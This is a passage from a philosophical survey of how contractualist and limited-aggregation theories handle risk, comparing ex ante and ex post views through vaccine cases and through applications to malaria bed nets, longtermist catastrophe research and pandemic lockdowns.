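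He also shows that the repair fails when the passengers face different harms. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that we can help nobody on the ship. In that case, a large group has claims of 0.1 to a small benefit, which discount to 0.05. There are also ten other states, each with a 5 percent chance, in which we could satisfy one claim, ranging from 1 down to 0.55 in steps of 0.05. If we merge these states into a 50 percent chance of satisfying a claim of at least 0.55, that claim discounts to 0.275. This is less than six times 0.05, so the small benefits count. But if one known passenger had a 50 percent chance of benefiting by 0.6, her discounted claim would be 0.3, and the small benefits would be irrelevant. We would therefore do more for the known passenger than for the ship, although the ship's possible survivor would usually have more to gain.

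Steuwer concludes that these failures strengthen the case for the ex ante view. They do show that we can't simply add up claims state by state. But an ex post theorist could average the possible survivor's claim over the ten states instead of using its minimum. The average is 0.05 × 7.75, or about 0.39, which is more than six times 0.05. This is the method of ranking victims. It also gives the right answers in Uncertain Rescue and Desperate Rescue, though Steuwer's Gas case still counts against it.

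### Lazar's combined rule

Lazar sets four conditions that a theory of limited aggregation under risk should meet:

- Many small risks of death can outweigh one person's larger risk.
- No number of headaches can outweigh one person's high risk of death.
- Enough headaches can outweigh one person's tiny risk of death. People may drive after taking a headache pill, even though a rare side effect could cause a crash.
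- It can be permissible to start a long series of choices that each impose a tiny risk for minor benefits, even if someone will probably die in the end. We plant trees beside highways because they look nice, although sooner or later a driver will hit one.

An ex ante version fails the first condition, because it would spare one person a 50 percent risk of death rather than spare any number of people a risk of 1 in 10 million. An ex post version fails the last. Lazar's final rule uses prospects to decide who has a claim and outcomes to decide what can defeat it:

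1. For each person, work out her expected loss if we choose against her.
2. Compare this with the full harm that each person on the other side might suffer, and ignore any harm that is far too small.
3. Discount the remaining harms by their probability and add them up. If the total is so large that she would have to accept her own loss to prevent it, she has no claim.
4. Take together all the claims that one option would satisfy. If the relevant expected harms on the other side outweigh them, set these claims aside too.
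5. Satisfy the strongest set of claims that remains. If none remains, we may choose the option with the best expected total well-being.

Lazar added the fourth step to avoid a wasteful result. Suppose Xavier would have to accept a 50 percent risk of death to prevent 100 expected deaths but not to prevent 99. Without the fourth step, we could spare him that risk and let 99 people die.

The rule discounts the claim that someone wants to protect but not the harms that compete with it. In Ted's case, the New Yorkers' deaths are relevant, and 800 expected deaths outweigh his one. No New Yorker has a claim either, since each would have to accept a tiny risk to save Ted's life. We may therefore save the New Yorkers. Headaches are too small to count against a 90 percent risk of death for Xavier, but they count against a risk of 1 in 10,000. Lazar thinks Xavier would have to accept the smaller risk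 to prevent nine million expected headaches.

Steuwer suggests that the problems of the ex post approach also cast doubt on Lazar's rule, because it has an ex post part. But it handles two of the three rescues correctly, as this table shows for cases with enough people in the competing group:

| Case | Plausible answer | Test within each state | Test across states, undiscounted | Test across states, discounted | Lazar's final rule |
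|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain Rescue | Rescue | Sore throats | Rescue | Rescue | Rescue |
| Desperate Rescue | Treat the pain | Treat the pain | Rescue | Treat the pain | Treat the pain |
| Anonymous Rescue | Rescue | Small benefits | Rescue | Small benefits | Small benefits |

Lazar accepts the kind of result that is objectionable in Anonymous Rescue. If one unknown person in a billion will die unless we let many others have headaches, then under his rule nobody has a claim, and we may prevent the headaches. If we know who the person is, we must save her. He defends the difference by comparing claims with duties of rescue, which depend on what we know. Someone could probably prevent a murder in Brazil right now by phoning the right person, but she does no wrong by not calling, because she doesn't know whom to call.

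The comparison is imperfect because the caller's ignorance stops her from helping, whereas we could save the unknown person by letting the headaches happen. The ministry that lost its list of doomed children could likewise save them all with Vaccine 1 without knowing their names. Lazar's rule also seems to make the ambulance's tiny risk decisive, since that risk shifts the balance of relevant expected harms against the person who needs the ambulance.

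### One choice or a hundred thousand

According to Lazar, Horton's 2017 paper argues that an ex post theory fails over a long series of choices. Lazar illustrates the problem with his own ex post rule. In a single choice, we can either spare Xavier a 1 in 100,000 risk of death or spare each member of a large group a 90 percent chance of a headache. If the group is large enough, the rule tells us to prevent the headaches. Now suppose we must decide in advance whether to prevent the headaches in 100,000 such choices, each with a different Xavier and a different group. Doing so would lead to one expected death, and anyone would have to accept a headache to prevent a death. The rule therefore forbids the series, although it approves each choice in it.

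Horton briefly considers and rejects a theory that combines the two views. Lazar thinks his own combination avoids the objection. In his example, 9,000 choices each impose a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, so the expected number of deaths is 0.9. Each person at risk would have to accept her tiny risk to prevent so many headaches, and each headache sufferer would have to accept a headache to prevent 0.9 deaths. Nobody has a claim, so the right choice depends on total well-being, and preventing enough headaches can be right whether we look at one choice or all of them.

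This answer works only if each choice endangers a different person. Suppose Xavier bears the risk every time. His chance of dying over the whole series is 1 − 0.9999⁹⁰⁰⁰, or about 59 percent, which is surely high enough to make headaches irrelevant. Lazar's rule therefore forbids the series. But it permits us to prevent the headaches on each occasion, because Xavier then faces a risk of only 1 in 10,000, and the risks he has already survived don't strengthen his claim.

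An ex post theorist could instead judge a series by its parts, so that a series is permissible if every choice in it is. She could still forbid a single act that would probably kill someone to prevent headaches. Lazar thinks this view is possible but far-fetched, and says it would need a theory of how the rightness of a series depends on the rightness of its parts. The view would also leave Xavier with no objection to a policy that will probably kill him.

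In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, Horton (2020) argues that limited aggregation gives unacceptable answers when people face risks and make several decisions.

Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same problem arises without any risk. Suppose we are about to save one person's life and can switch to saving enough people's legs. We should switch. We can then switch again to saving a much larger number of fingers, and again we should. But if a lost finger is relevant to a lost leg and not to a death, these two switches, which each seem right, lead to an outcome that it would have been wrong to choose over saving the life at the start.

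Wu concludes that the real conflict is between limited aggregation and certain principles about choices over time, and argues that we should reject the principles. One reason is that they conflict with common intuitions about parity, where neither of two options is better but they are not exactly equal either. Someone might reasonably leave a teaching job for a nursing job and later leave nursing for a slightly worse teaching job, even though it would have been foolish to swap the first teaching job for the second.

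If Wu is right, limited aggregationists do not need a special answer to Horton about risk, but they still need to explain how a series of permissible choices can lead to a forbidden result. Risk makes that explanation more urgent. Few people ever have to choose between lives, legs and fingers in turn, while a road authority regularly accepts slightly higher risks, often to the same drivers, in exchange for slightly shorter journeys.

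## Combining the two views

Lazar's rule is one way to draw on both prospects and outcomes. Many people would give the million children Vaccine 2, as the ex ante view implies, but would spare the hostage in the ordinary glass box, as the ex post view implies. Other combinations try to reconcile these two reactions.

Most of these proposals have to treat Vaccine 2 differently from Vaccine 3, although about 1,000 children die under either. To see where each proposal draws the line between them, suppose doctors know only that the 1,000 children whom Vaccine 3 will fail belong to a particular group of *n* children. The doctors know exactly which children will die if *n* is 1,000, and know no more than the ministry that lost its list if *n* is a million. In between, each child in the group has a 1,000/*n* risk of dying and the other children have none.

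### Counting risk as a burden

Suikkanen keeps the ex post standpoint but adds a new ground for objecting. He borrows an example from Lenman in which Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith. If the gun does not fire, Smith can still object that Jones put him at serious risk. If it does fire, Smith has that objection in addition to the one against being killed. Suikkanen thinks that people can object to moral principles in the same way, both for the harm they suffered and for the risk under which they lived. Contractualists let one person add up her own burdens, so the two objections combine. (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's idea of including past chances in an outcome is similar, but concerns fairness.)

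Under Vaccine 1, each child has a paralysed leg and has also lived with the certainty of getting one. Under Vaccine 2, an unlucky child dies after living with a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. Suikkanen thinks the risk under Vaccine 1 is much more serious, perhaps serious enough to make the combined objection to Vaccine 1 stronger than the combined objection to Vaccine 2.

He gives no formula, but says that the seriousness of a risk depends on how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. The simplest formula multiplies the two and applies a weight, *k*:

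objection = harm suffered + *k* × (possible harm × its probability)

If we measure harms from full health, a paralysed leg counts as 2 and death as 10. The strongest objections are then:

- **Vaccine 1:** 2 + 2*k*
- **Vaccine 2:** 10 + 0.01*k*
- **Vaccine 3:** 10 + 10*k*

Vaccine 3 always comes last. This improves on the ordinary ex post view, under which Vaccines 2 and 3 tie. Suikkanen explains that a doomed child has lived under a more serious risk than an unlucky one. Vaccine 2 beats Vaccine 1 if *k* is more than about 4. In the 26 hostages case, we should let the villain kill the person in the ordinary box only if *k* is at least about 99. Any value of *k* between about 4 and 99 therefore fits both common reactions.

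But 4 is already a very high weight. It makes the certainty of getting a paralysed leg four times as bad as the paralysed leg itself. Another formula would not help, because Vaccine 2 can be the better choice only if facing certain paralysis is at least 8 points worse than facing a tiny risk of death, and the paralysis itself is only 2 points bad. On the simple formula, someone who escapes unharmed from a 1 in 4 risk of death also has about as strong an objection as someone who dies after facing almost no risk. Suikkanen himself suggests that Smith's objection to the risk may be much weaker than his objection to being killed, but at this weight it would be two thirds as strong.

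Suikkanen leaves the weight open. He argues that whichever verdicts turn out to be plausible, some version of his view will match them, so ex ante theorists can't object to what it implies. This is a good defence against counterexamples, but the view then can't guide anyone who doesn't already know the answer. It becomes useful only if we set the weight using clear cases and then accept what it implies in other cases.

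If we set *k* at 5 so that Vaccine 2 wins, a doomed child in the group of *n* has an objection of 10 + 50,000/*n* to Vaccine 3, and the objection to Vaccine 1 is 12. The ministry should then use Vaccine 3 once the group has more than 25,000 members, as it does in the case of the lost list. Suikkanen says that his view avoids giving moral weight to irrelevant information about identity because nobody discounts the harm itself. But the objection to risk depends on that information, and this objection has to be strong for Vaccine 2 to win.

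He might avoid this result by measuring risk differently. He defines it by how often a harm occurs in the general population, but allows that people may have extra risks as members of narrower groups. Under the lost-list vaccine, a doomed child belongs to a population in which 1 in 1,000 die and to the group of children with the trait, all of whom die. If the child's risk is measured by the narrower group, the ministry should choose Vaccine 1. His view therefore needs a rule for choosing the group, and Mahtani raised the same problem about names.

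The problem also affects Suikkanen's treatment of Miners. If we leave Jones in the shaft, he dies and also finds that he can't rely on others to help him in an emergency. Miners who die in later accidents don't have this extra objection, so Suikkanen thinks an ex post theorist should rescue Jones when there are 100 other miners. With a million, rescuing him would lead to about 20,000 deaths. He argues that a general principle requiring such rescues would put everyone at serious risk, and that an accident victim's objections to this risk and to her death would together outweigh Jones's. But giving up the safety work adds the same 2 percentage points to each miner's risk whether he has 99 colleagues or 999,999. The risk is greater in the second case only if we average it over the whole society, and a man in the small mine could reasonably complain that the average understates his own risk.

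### Sorting cases by conflict

Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, rejects the assumption that one method must fit every case. He uses the ex ante model where people's claims align and the ex post model where there is a known conflict. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, quotes the test that separates them:

- A case is *conflict-free* if everyone affected, "given what they know and could readily come to know", should want the same choice, and the chooser has no reason to treat the case differently.
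- A case involves *known conflict* if the chooser or the people affected can identify, by name or by definite description, who has which of the competing claims.

Walen treats the ex post model as basic. People may depart from it because they can waive their claims, as a patient does when she agrees to an operation and so gives up her complaint if it goes badly. He also thinks people sometimes have a duty to waive a claim for the sake of others.

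The choice between Vaccines 1 and 2 involves no conflict, so Walen's ministry should choose Vaccine 2. The choice between Vaccines 1 and 3 involves a known conflict, so the ministry should choose Vaccine 1. Vaccines 2 and 3 also involve a conflict, because the doomed children want Vaccine 2 while every other child would be slightly safer with Vaccine 3. The ex post method described earlier ranks these two equally. These verdicts make Vaccine 2 better than Vaccine 1, Vaccine 1 better than Vaccine 3, and Vaccine 3 as good as Vaccine 2, so they can't form a consistent ranking.

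The group of *n* children provides a borderline case. If the group has 5,100 members, each has a 19.6 percent risk of dying under Vaccine 3, so her expected utility is 8.04, slightly more than the 8 she would get from Vaccine 1. Everyone wants Vaccine 3, so the ex ante model applies and 1,000 children die. If the group has 4,900 members, each has an expected utility of 7.96 under Vaccine 3 and prefers Vaccine 1. The interests now conflict, so the ex post model applies and everyone lives. A small change in the children's prospects therefore raises the strongest claim against Vaccine 3 from 0 to 8.

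Walen can soften this jump because he does not require perfect agreement. Claims need only "come close enough to aligning" that one group should waive theirs. A child who prefers Vaccine 1 by 0.04 should probably waive that claim to spare others a paralysed leg, but a child who is certain to die should not. It is hard to say where the duty to waive ends. If people must waive any claim that is weaker ex ante than someone else's, the line falls at 2,500 children, exactly as it does on Frick's view. The same rule would require every Californian in Otsuka's Wheel to waive her claim for the sake of Bob Johnson's leg, and the ex post model would no longer protect anyone from a thinly spread risk. Walen therefore needs a standard for waiving that does more than compare prospects.

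The phrase "could readily come to know" also helps, because a ministry that could restore its lost list for free can't make the case conflict-free by leaving the file closed. But if finding the names would take months of work, the test seems to allow Vaccine 3, so the children's lives depend on how hard the search is. The reference to definite descriptions causes the opposite problem. "The youngest child with the trait" is a definite description, which suggests that the lost list involves a known conflict after all. But so is "the youngest child whom Vaccine 2 will fail", and if that counts, even Vaccine 2 is not conflict-free.

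Rüger shows how easily a case can move from one side of Walen's test to the other. One option gives a million people a 99.99 percent risk of losing a leg, while the other gives 10,000 different people a 10 percent risk of death. Their interests conflict, so by Walen's test we should protect the 10,000. If nobody knows who belongs to which group, each person faces either a 99 percent risk of losing a leg or a 0.1 percent risk of death. Everyone then wants the second option, even though about 1,000 people would die.

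Rüger argues that a hybrid should satisfy both ex ante Pareto and a principle close to full information, and rest on a morally important difference between the two kinds of case. He thinks Walen's view does neither. The ex ante model still violates the second principle in conflict-free cases where the number of victims is fixed. He also says that if people can waive ex post claims, then the ex post view is correct about claims, and autonomy is a separate reason to set some of them aside. This seems right. It does not show that Walen's verdicts are wrong, but it means that they depend on when a waiver is valid, and a million young children have not actually waived anything.

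Walen also argues that a lawmaker who merely affirms that individual choices are permissible needs no new social perspective on risk. But one who regulates to deal with problems that emerge from many choices together is herself acting, and should assess her act by whichever model fits. This distinction would help an ex post theorist allow people to drive to the shops. But a government that merely allowed each flight would seemingly not have to count the ten people in Jeb's position whom debris will injure, while a government that redrew the flight paths to ease congestion would have to count them in full.

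### Letting well-being override claims

Frick thinks people's claims are only one kind of moral reason, and that concern for people's well-being in general can outweigh them. This is how he explains leaving Jones in the shaft when there are 1,000 other miners.

Rüger replies that an ex post theorist can do the same, by saying that Vaccine 1 minimises the strongest claim but that leaving a million children with only one working leg is too great a loss overall. On the usual scale, the total loss is 2,000,000 points with Vaccine 1 and about 10,000 with Vaccine 2. Each side can therefore reach the other's preferred verdict, and Suikkanen agrees that Frick gains no advantage here. Rüger also objects that a contractualist who turns to other principles whenever her theory gives the wrong answer has a theory with "too many free parameters", which predicts little and is hard to test.

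The complaint is fair if the theorist can adjust the weight of well-being from case to case. If she has to keep it fixed, the theory makes predictions, but they are bad for Frick. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work saves 20 expected lives, or 200 points, and the rescue saves 10 points. If a difference of 190 points can override Jones's claim of 10, then a difference of 1,990,000 points should override a doomed child's claim of 8 against Vaccine 3. The ministry would have to abandon the 1,000 named children, which Frick wants to avoid.

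He might say that only lives count for this purpose, not legs. But about 1,000 more children die with Vaccine 2 than with Vaccine 1. If 20 lives can override Jones's claim, 1,000 lives should override a child's claim of 1.99 to avoid a paralysed leg, and Frick would have to give up Vaccine 2. Vaccines 2 and 3 also lead to the same expected totals, so a consideration that depends only on totals cannot favour one of them over Vaccine 1 and Vaccine 1 over the other. Frick wants to rank Vaccine 1 between them. He can do so only if a million legs and a thousand lives roughly balance, or if the overriding reasons also depend on how risk falls on each person.

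### People's attitudes to risk

The ex ante view, as Frick applies it, also assumes that everyone should judge gambles by expected utility. Two people can agree about how bad death and paralysis are and still disagree about whether to run a 15 percent risk of one to avoid the other. The more cautious person might reasonably reject a risk that the ex ante view allows.

The philosopher Lara Buchak represents such caution by starting with the utility of the worst outcome and adding the possible improvement, multiplied by a function of its probability instead of the probability itself. A cautious person might use the square. She would then value a vaccine with a risk *r* of death at 10(1 − *r*)² instead of 10(1 − *r*), and would prefer it to Vaccine 1 only if the risk were below 10.6 percent, not 20 percent. Vaccine 2 scores 9.98, still well above Vaccine 1.

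A contractualist could average the population's attitudes to risk and permit only risks below the resulting limit. If half the parents were as cautious as this and half were not cautious at all, the limit would be about 15 percent. A vaccine with a 14 percent risk would then be permissible, although half the parents would have refused it. The cautious half could object that other people's boldness is no reason to expose their children to the risk. But letting the most cautious person decide would rule out almost everything. A contractualist may reply that she considers only the reasons people in a given position normally have, and that the average shows what is normal. This reply is convincing when someone objects out of an eccentric fear, but less convincing when half the population objects.

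Adjusting for attitudes does not distinguish Vaccine 2 from the lost-list vaccine either, because each child's odds are the same under both. The last column of the table gives the number of children, *n*, above which the ministry should use Vaccine 3 instead of Vaccine 1.

| Proposal | Vaccine 1 or 2 | Vaccine 1 or 3 | Vaccine 2 or 3 | Group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suikkanen, weight of 4 | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 2 | Never |
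| Suikkanen, weight of 5 | Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 2 | 25,000 |
| Walen, if any conflict counts | Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 1 | Tie | 5,000 |
| Frick, claims alone | Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 2 | 2,500 |
| Frick, if everyone is cautious | Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 2 | 4,400 |
| Frick, if total well-being overrides claims | Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 3 | Vaccine 2 | Any size |
| Ex post, if total well-being overrides claims | Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 3 | Tie | Any size |

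Anyone who ranks Vaccine 2 above Vaccine 1 and Vaccine 1 above Vaccine 3, and who treats the lost list like Vaccine 2, has to draw a line somewhere between 1,000 children and a million. Frick draws the lowest such line. He would allow the ministry to use Vaccine 3 when 2,600 children each have a 38 percent risk of death, to spare the rest a paralysed leg. Steuwer's objective ex ante view needs no line here, because the 1,000 children are doomed however little the doctors know, but it has to draw one between settled and unsettled fates.

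## Applying the views to bed nets, lockdowns and catastrophes

Charities and governments often must choose between helping a few people a great deal and giving many people a small chance of a great benefit. Insecticide-treated bed nets are a useful first example because researchers have estimated both how much a net helps one child and how many lives a whole campaign saves.

### Bed nets

The charity evaluator GiveWell (2026) has published its estimates for a $9.6 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which supplies nets in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In outline, they are:

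1. The money is enough to reach about 400,000 children under five, counting the cost of both buying and delivering the nets.
2. About a quarter of these children would have slept under a net anyway, so the campaign protects roughly 300,000 more.
3. Malaria kills about 1.1 percent of under-fives in Ituri each year. Nets halve that risk and last about 1.5 years.

Each extra child's risk of death therefore falls by

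0.011 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.00825

or about 1 in 120. Across 300,000 children, that comes to about 2,500 deaths averted. After further adjustments, GiveWell puts the cost of saving a life at about $3,700.

Suppose the same $9.6 million could instead pay for the only treatment that will save a patient called Ruth. If death counts as a loss of 10 points, then on the ex ante view each child has a claim of 0.0825 to a net. Ruth's claim is 10, about 120 times as strong, so a strict ex ante theorist must treat Ruth and let about 2,500 children die. The theorist would have to treat Ruth even if the treatment had only a 1 percent chance of working, since her claim would still be 0.1. Limited aggregation helps little if we discount claims for risk before comparing them. On the six-to-one threshold from Ted's case, the children's claims count only if Ruth's chance of rescue is below about 5 percent.

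The ex post view favors the nets. If the children's risks are independent, about 2,000 of their ranked claims are above 9.99. These practically tie with Ruth's claim, so the greater number decides. GiveWell is unsure about several of its inputs, but this hardly matters, because even at the bottom of its likely range for malaria mortality, 0.44 percent a year, the nets would still save about 1,000 lives. A risk that all the children share would matter more. If there were a 10 percent chance that fighting in Ituri would stop the campaign altogether, the strongest ranked claims would fall to about 9. A theorist who did not treat 9 and 10 as tied would then have to save Ruth.

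How we work out the claims decides this case, before we compare any of them. Spending more does not change the result on the ex ante view, either. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes a much larger grant to AMF, which GiveWell expects to avert about 67,000 deaths. Covering more children does not strengthen any one child's claim, so the view would still favor treating Ruth if her treatment cost $276 million.

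### If contractualism, then bed nets?

It may therefore seem surprising that Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* recommends nets on ex ante grounds. The essay compares them with efforts to reduce existential risk, such as the risk that an asteroid will wipe out humanity. Its argument has three steps:

1. When outcomes are certain, contractualists should prevent a few grave harms rather than any number of tiny ones, as in Scanlon's case of the technician in the transmitter room.
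2. The same holds for risks if we adopt the ex ante view. A tiny reduction in someone's risk of death counts like a tiny harm.
3. Donors can do a great deal for some of the world's poorest people, but can reduce anyone's risk of dying in a global catastrophe only very slightly. The poorest people therefore have much stronger claims.

The comparison is sound. A project that cut everyone's risk of dying in a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 would give each person a claim of 0.001, about 80 times weaker than a child's claim to a net. But the essay also says that contractualism favours charities like AMF because of their "high probability of significant impact". AMF is very likely to save somebody, but the ex ante view counts its probability of saving any particular child, which is under 1 percent.

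Critics pressed this point in the online discussion of the essay. If curing one patient of a rare disease cost $1 billion, a tax of about $3 per American would pay for it. Each person's claim to keep $3 is far weaker than the patient's claim to live, so the ex ante view seems to require the tax. At GiveWell's cost per life saved in Ituri, $1 billion spent on nets would save about 270,000 lives, but each child's claim to a net is also far weaker than the patient's claim. The critics concluded that contractualism favors funding expensive rescues over AMF.

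The essay's defence was that a donor need only rank the options she is seriously considering. If these are nets and existential risk, contractualism favours nets. That is a fair reply to someone who wants to spend everything on preventing extinction, but it makes the title's conclusion depend on the donor not also considering a costly rescue, and hospitals have patients who need one every day. An ex ante theorist could instead say, as Frick does about Miners, that saving enough lives outweighs the strongest claim.

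Rethink Priorities also tries to let numbers count within contractualism. Suppose we can save Nora from death or *n* other people from paraplegia. If *n* is 1, we should save Nora. If *n* is 2, Rethink Priorities argues, simply saving Nora would treat the second person as though he were not there, so we should move some way towards the group, perhaps by holding a lottery weighted in Nora's favour. As we add people one at a time, we eventually reach a number at which we should save the group. The second person's complaint is the weak point, because we have not ignored him if we noticed his claim and found it weaker than Nora's. Scanlon's original argument avoids this problem because it concerns equal claims.

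Another objection to the ex ante view concerns the search for good charities. Suppose Ann is certain to get our help unless we investigate whether Bob or Cath should have it instead, in which case each of the three has a one in three chance. Ann would lose 67 percentage points and the others would gain 33 each, so Ann's claim against investigating is the strongest. But if we first consider only Bob, Ann loses 50 points and Bob gains 50, so their claims tie and we may investigate. If we then add Cath, Ann and Bob lose 17 points each and she gains 33, so we should add her. The ex ante view therefore forbids considering Bob and Cath together but allows considering them one after the other.

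### A small chance of preventing a vast disaster

Longtermists hold that we have compelling moral reasons to improve the prospects of people in the very far future. Curran reports that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill put the expected number of these people at 100 trillion or more, so even a tiny improvement in each person's prospects adds up to an enormous expected benefit. Curran argues that this should not persuade people who reject aggregation, whichever view of risk they take.

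The argument uses an example to represent long-term projects. A philanthropist called Arthur can either pay for operations for ten patients, who will die without them and almost certainly live with them, or fund research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one in a million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all, and his donation would halve that risk. The research would save 100,000,000 × 0.0000005 = 50 lives in expectation, five times as many as the operations.

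The ex ante part is short. Each patient has a claim of almost 10, while each resident of the country has a claim of 0.000005. The patients' claims are about two million times as strong, so a strict theorist treats them. To show that limited aggregation gives the same answer, Curran uses a version of Voorhoeve's original test of what people may put first. Harry sees a child choking across a road where a car might, very improbably, come out of nowhere and kill him. He must cross. Tiny risks of death are therefore irrelevant to near-certain death, and we may not add them up. (Lazar would object that we should also ask what one person must give up for a whole group.)

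The ex post part depends on how the risks are connected. If each resident had a separate risk, about 100 would die without the research and about 50 with it, so the ex post view would favour the research. But an AI catastrophe of this kind kills everyone or no one, so every ranked claim is only 0.000005, as in Steuwer's Gas case. Arthur also can't tell the patients that other people would die if he saved them, because he is almost certain that nobody would.

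| Option | Expected lives saved | Strongest ex ante claim | Strongest ex post claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat Ruth | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Nets in Ituri | 2,500 | 0.08 | About 10 |
| Arthur's ten patients | 10 | About 10 | About 10 |
| AI research, separate risks | 50 | 0.000005 | 9.97 |
| AI research, shared risk | 50 | 0.000005 | 0.000005 |

On the ex ante view, the small change in each person's prospects decides the result. On the ex post view, the research loses because the risk is shared. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran argues that contractualism in particular is largely incompatible with longtermism. Curran concludes that in Arthur's situation it would be *wrong* to fund a long-term project, which is a stronger claim than that we need not fund such projects.

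### Where a critic can resist

Many catastrophes may be far more probable than one in a million, but Curran answers that claims depend on how much a project reduces the risk, not on how large the risk was to begin with, and that we can seldom change the far future predictably. The second point is empirical and could be false of some projects. A donation that cut a shared risk of death by 1 percentage point would give each person a claim of 0.1, slightly more than a child's claim to a net in Ituri. Curran allows for exceptions, such as money left in trust, and for the possibility that future people will be so badly off that small improvements in their prospects deserve extra weight.

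A limited aggregationist can also test whether claims are relevant before discounting them. A resident's death is clearly relevant to a patient's, so all the residents' discounted claims would count, for a total of 500 against the patients' 100. Curran replies with the example of a new flight path over an island that has one inhabitant. If we test for relevance first, his possible death makes every passenger's convenience irrelevant, so we may not open the route however tiny the risk to him.

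This reply succeeds against testing undiscounted harms on both sides, but Lazar's rule discounts only the claim that someone wants to protect. The islander's discounted claim is so weak that the passengers' convenience counts against it. The patients' claims are strong, but the residents' deaths are just as serious, and the 50 expected deaths outweigh the ten. Lazar's rule therefore seems to permit both the flight path and the research. Curran suggests that there may be no consistent theory that lets us work on catastrophic risks and forbids us to let a train run over one man so that its passengers arrive on time. Lazar's rule seems to do both, since a late arrival is too small a harm to count against near-certain death. The drawback is that extremely improbable benefits can take priority if enough people share them. Cutting the risk of death by one in a trillion for 100 trillion people would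 save 100 lives in expectation, and so would take priority over saving the ten patients.

The ex post part of the argument also depends on how many projects we judge together. Suppose a flood barrier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a town of 10,000 people who would otherwise all drown. It saves ten lives in expectation, but each resident's ex post claim is only 0.01, on a scale where a claim to be saved from certain death is 10. On this view, a mayor should spend the money on a single dying patient instead. But if a government is deciding whether to build barriers for 5,000 such towns, with independent risks, it is more than 99 percent certain to save at least one, so the strongest ranked claim is above 9.9. Steuwer's example of the counties and the state raised the same difficulty. Curran accepts that the argument probably counts against many present-day measures against natural disasters,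 and that some readers will take this as a reason to reject non-aggregative theories rather than the measures.

Finally, many of the people whom longtermists want to help may never exist. What we do now affects who will be born, so it is hard to see how someone who owes her existence to our choice could complain about it. Curran sets this *non-identity problem* aside and assumes that future people have ordinary claims. Denying them claims would only strengthen the case for helping the patients.

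A critic who wants to help future people has more to gain from questioning how we discount their claims. Rethink Priorities argues that any given future person is so unlikely to be born that her claim is extremely weak. But that discount assumes the ex ante view. An ex post theorist can instead consider the claim of "the first child born in the year 3000", whoever that turns out to be. If humanity survives until then, there will almost certainly be such a child, so her claim is heavily discounted only if the project barely changes the chance of survival. The critic would still have to show that never being born is a loss to anyone.

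### Lockdowns

In a pandemic, by contrast, a lockdown imposes certain losses on almost everyone, and lifting it imposes a risk of death that is serious for some people and slight for others. John and Curran (2022), in *Costa, cancer and coronavirus*, reject cost-benefit analysis as a guide to these choices. They imagine a representative of the Costa coffee chain who shows that the costs of lockdown outweigh the benefits once officials count every customer's frustration at missing a daily coffee. They think officials should ignore her because such frustration is irrelevant when lives are at stake.

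They also think cost-benefit analysis overlooks who is endangering whom. In September 2020, Manchester Metropolitan University students were effectively banned from leaving their accommodation, although the virus posed little danger to most of them. The justification was that they might infect others. A law forcing women to have mammograms would be much harder to justify, even if its total benefits exceeded its costs, because a woman who skips the test threatens nobody else.

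Since anyone may spread the virus, John and Curran start from a strict lockdown for everybody, which they defend as proportionate self-defence. Groups can then propose exceptions. Officials should grant an exception if the strongest claim against it is weaker than the strongest claim against the full lockdown. Comparing the strongest claims would pick out the same policy from any starting point unless there was a tie.

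Schoolchildren are the clearest example, since their complaint about losing basic numeracy counts, while a complaint about not being able to swap Pokémon cards does not. Suppose, using invented figures, that closing schools takes 0.5 points from each of eight million children, and that opening them raises each of ten million older people's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points.

- **Ex ante:** an older person's claim is 0.01, far weaker than a child's 0.5, so the schools should open.
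- **Ex post:** about 10,000 older people will die if the schools open, and each of them has a claim of 10. The schools should stay closed, unless closing them does comparable harm to some children.

John and Curran choose the ex ante view. They compare imposing a 1 in 10 risk of death on ten people with imposing a one in a million risk on a million people, and find the second easier to justify, although each is expected to cause one death. In a footnote, they concede that this choice is controversial but suggest that the two views differ less from each other than either does from cost-benefit analysis. This is not true in the school example, where cost-benefit analysis would compare the children's total loss of 4,000,000 with the older people's 100,000 and support opening the schools, as the ex ante view does.

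Cancer is harder, because lockdowns delay diagnosis and so cause deaths too. Here John and Curran use limited aggregation. In their example, a million older people have claims of 0.4 against lifting the lockdown, and 500,000 potential cancer patients have claims of 0.7 against keeping it. The claims are close enough in strength to be relevant to each other, so they can be added up. The older people's claims total 400,000 and the patients' total 350,000, so the lockdown should stay. If we compared only the strongest claims, 0.7 would beat 0.4 and the lockdown would end.

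Their figures are arbitrary, but on the 10-point scale they would correspond to 4 and 7 percent risks of death. Now suppose that delayed diagnosis would kill 45,000 people, while lifting the lockdown would kill 40,000. If 500,000 patients each bear a 9 percent risk, their claims total 450,000 and the lockdown should end. If 50 million people each bear a 0.09 percent risk, each has a claim of 0.009, which is irrelevant beside a claim of 0.4, and the lockdown should continue. On the ex post view, it should end in both cases, because more people would die if it continued. John and Curran regard distinguishing such cases as an advantage over cost-benefit analysis. Someone who thinks that 5,000 extra deaths matter more than how thinly the risk is spread will see it as a disadvantage.

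The ex ante answer also depends on how officials divide the population. Suppose that 100,000 of the ten million older people live in care homes and face an extra risk of 6 percent if schools open, while the others face much less. A care home resident has a claim of 0.6, which is stronger than a child's 0.5 in a one-to-one comparison. John and Curran reply that governments must make policy for groups and consider their average members, and that contractualism can help decide which groups to recognise. They think a history of racism gives people a strong complaint against officials who do not record ethnicity, whereas people who share a genetic mutation have a weaker complaint if officials do not treat them as a group. But the care home residents' complaint about being averaged with healthier people seems strong for the same reason as their complaint about opening schools. If officials recognise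 every group with a complaint like this, they move towards assessing each person's risk.

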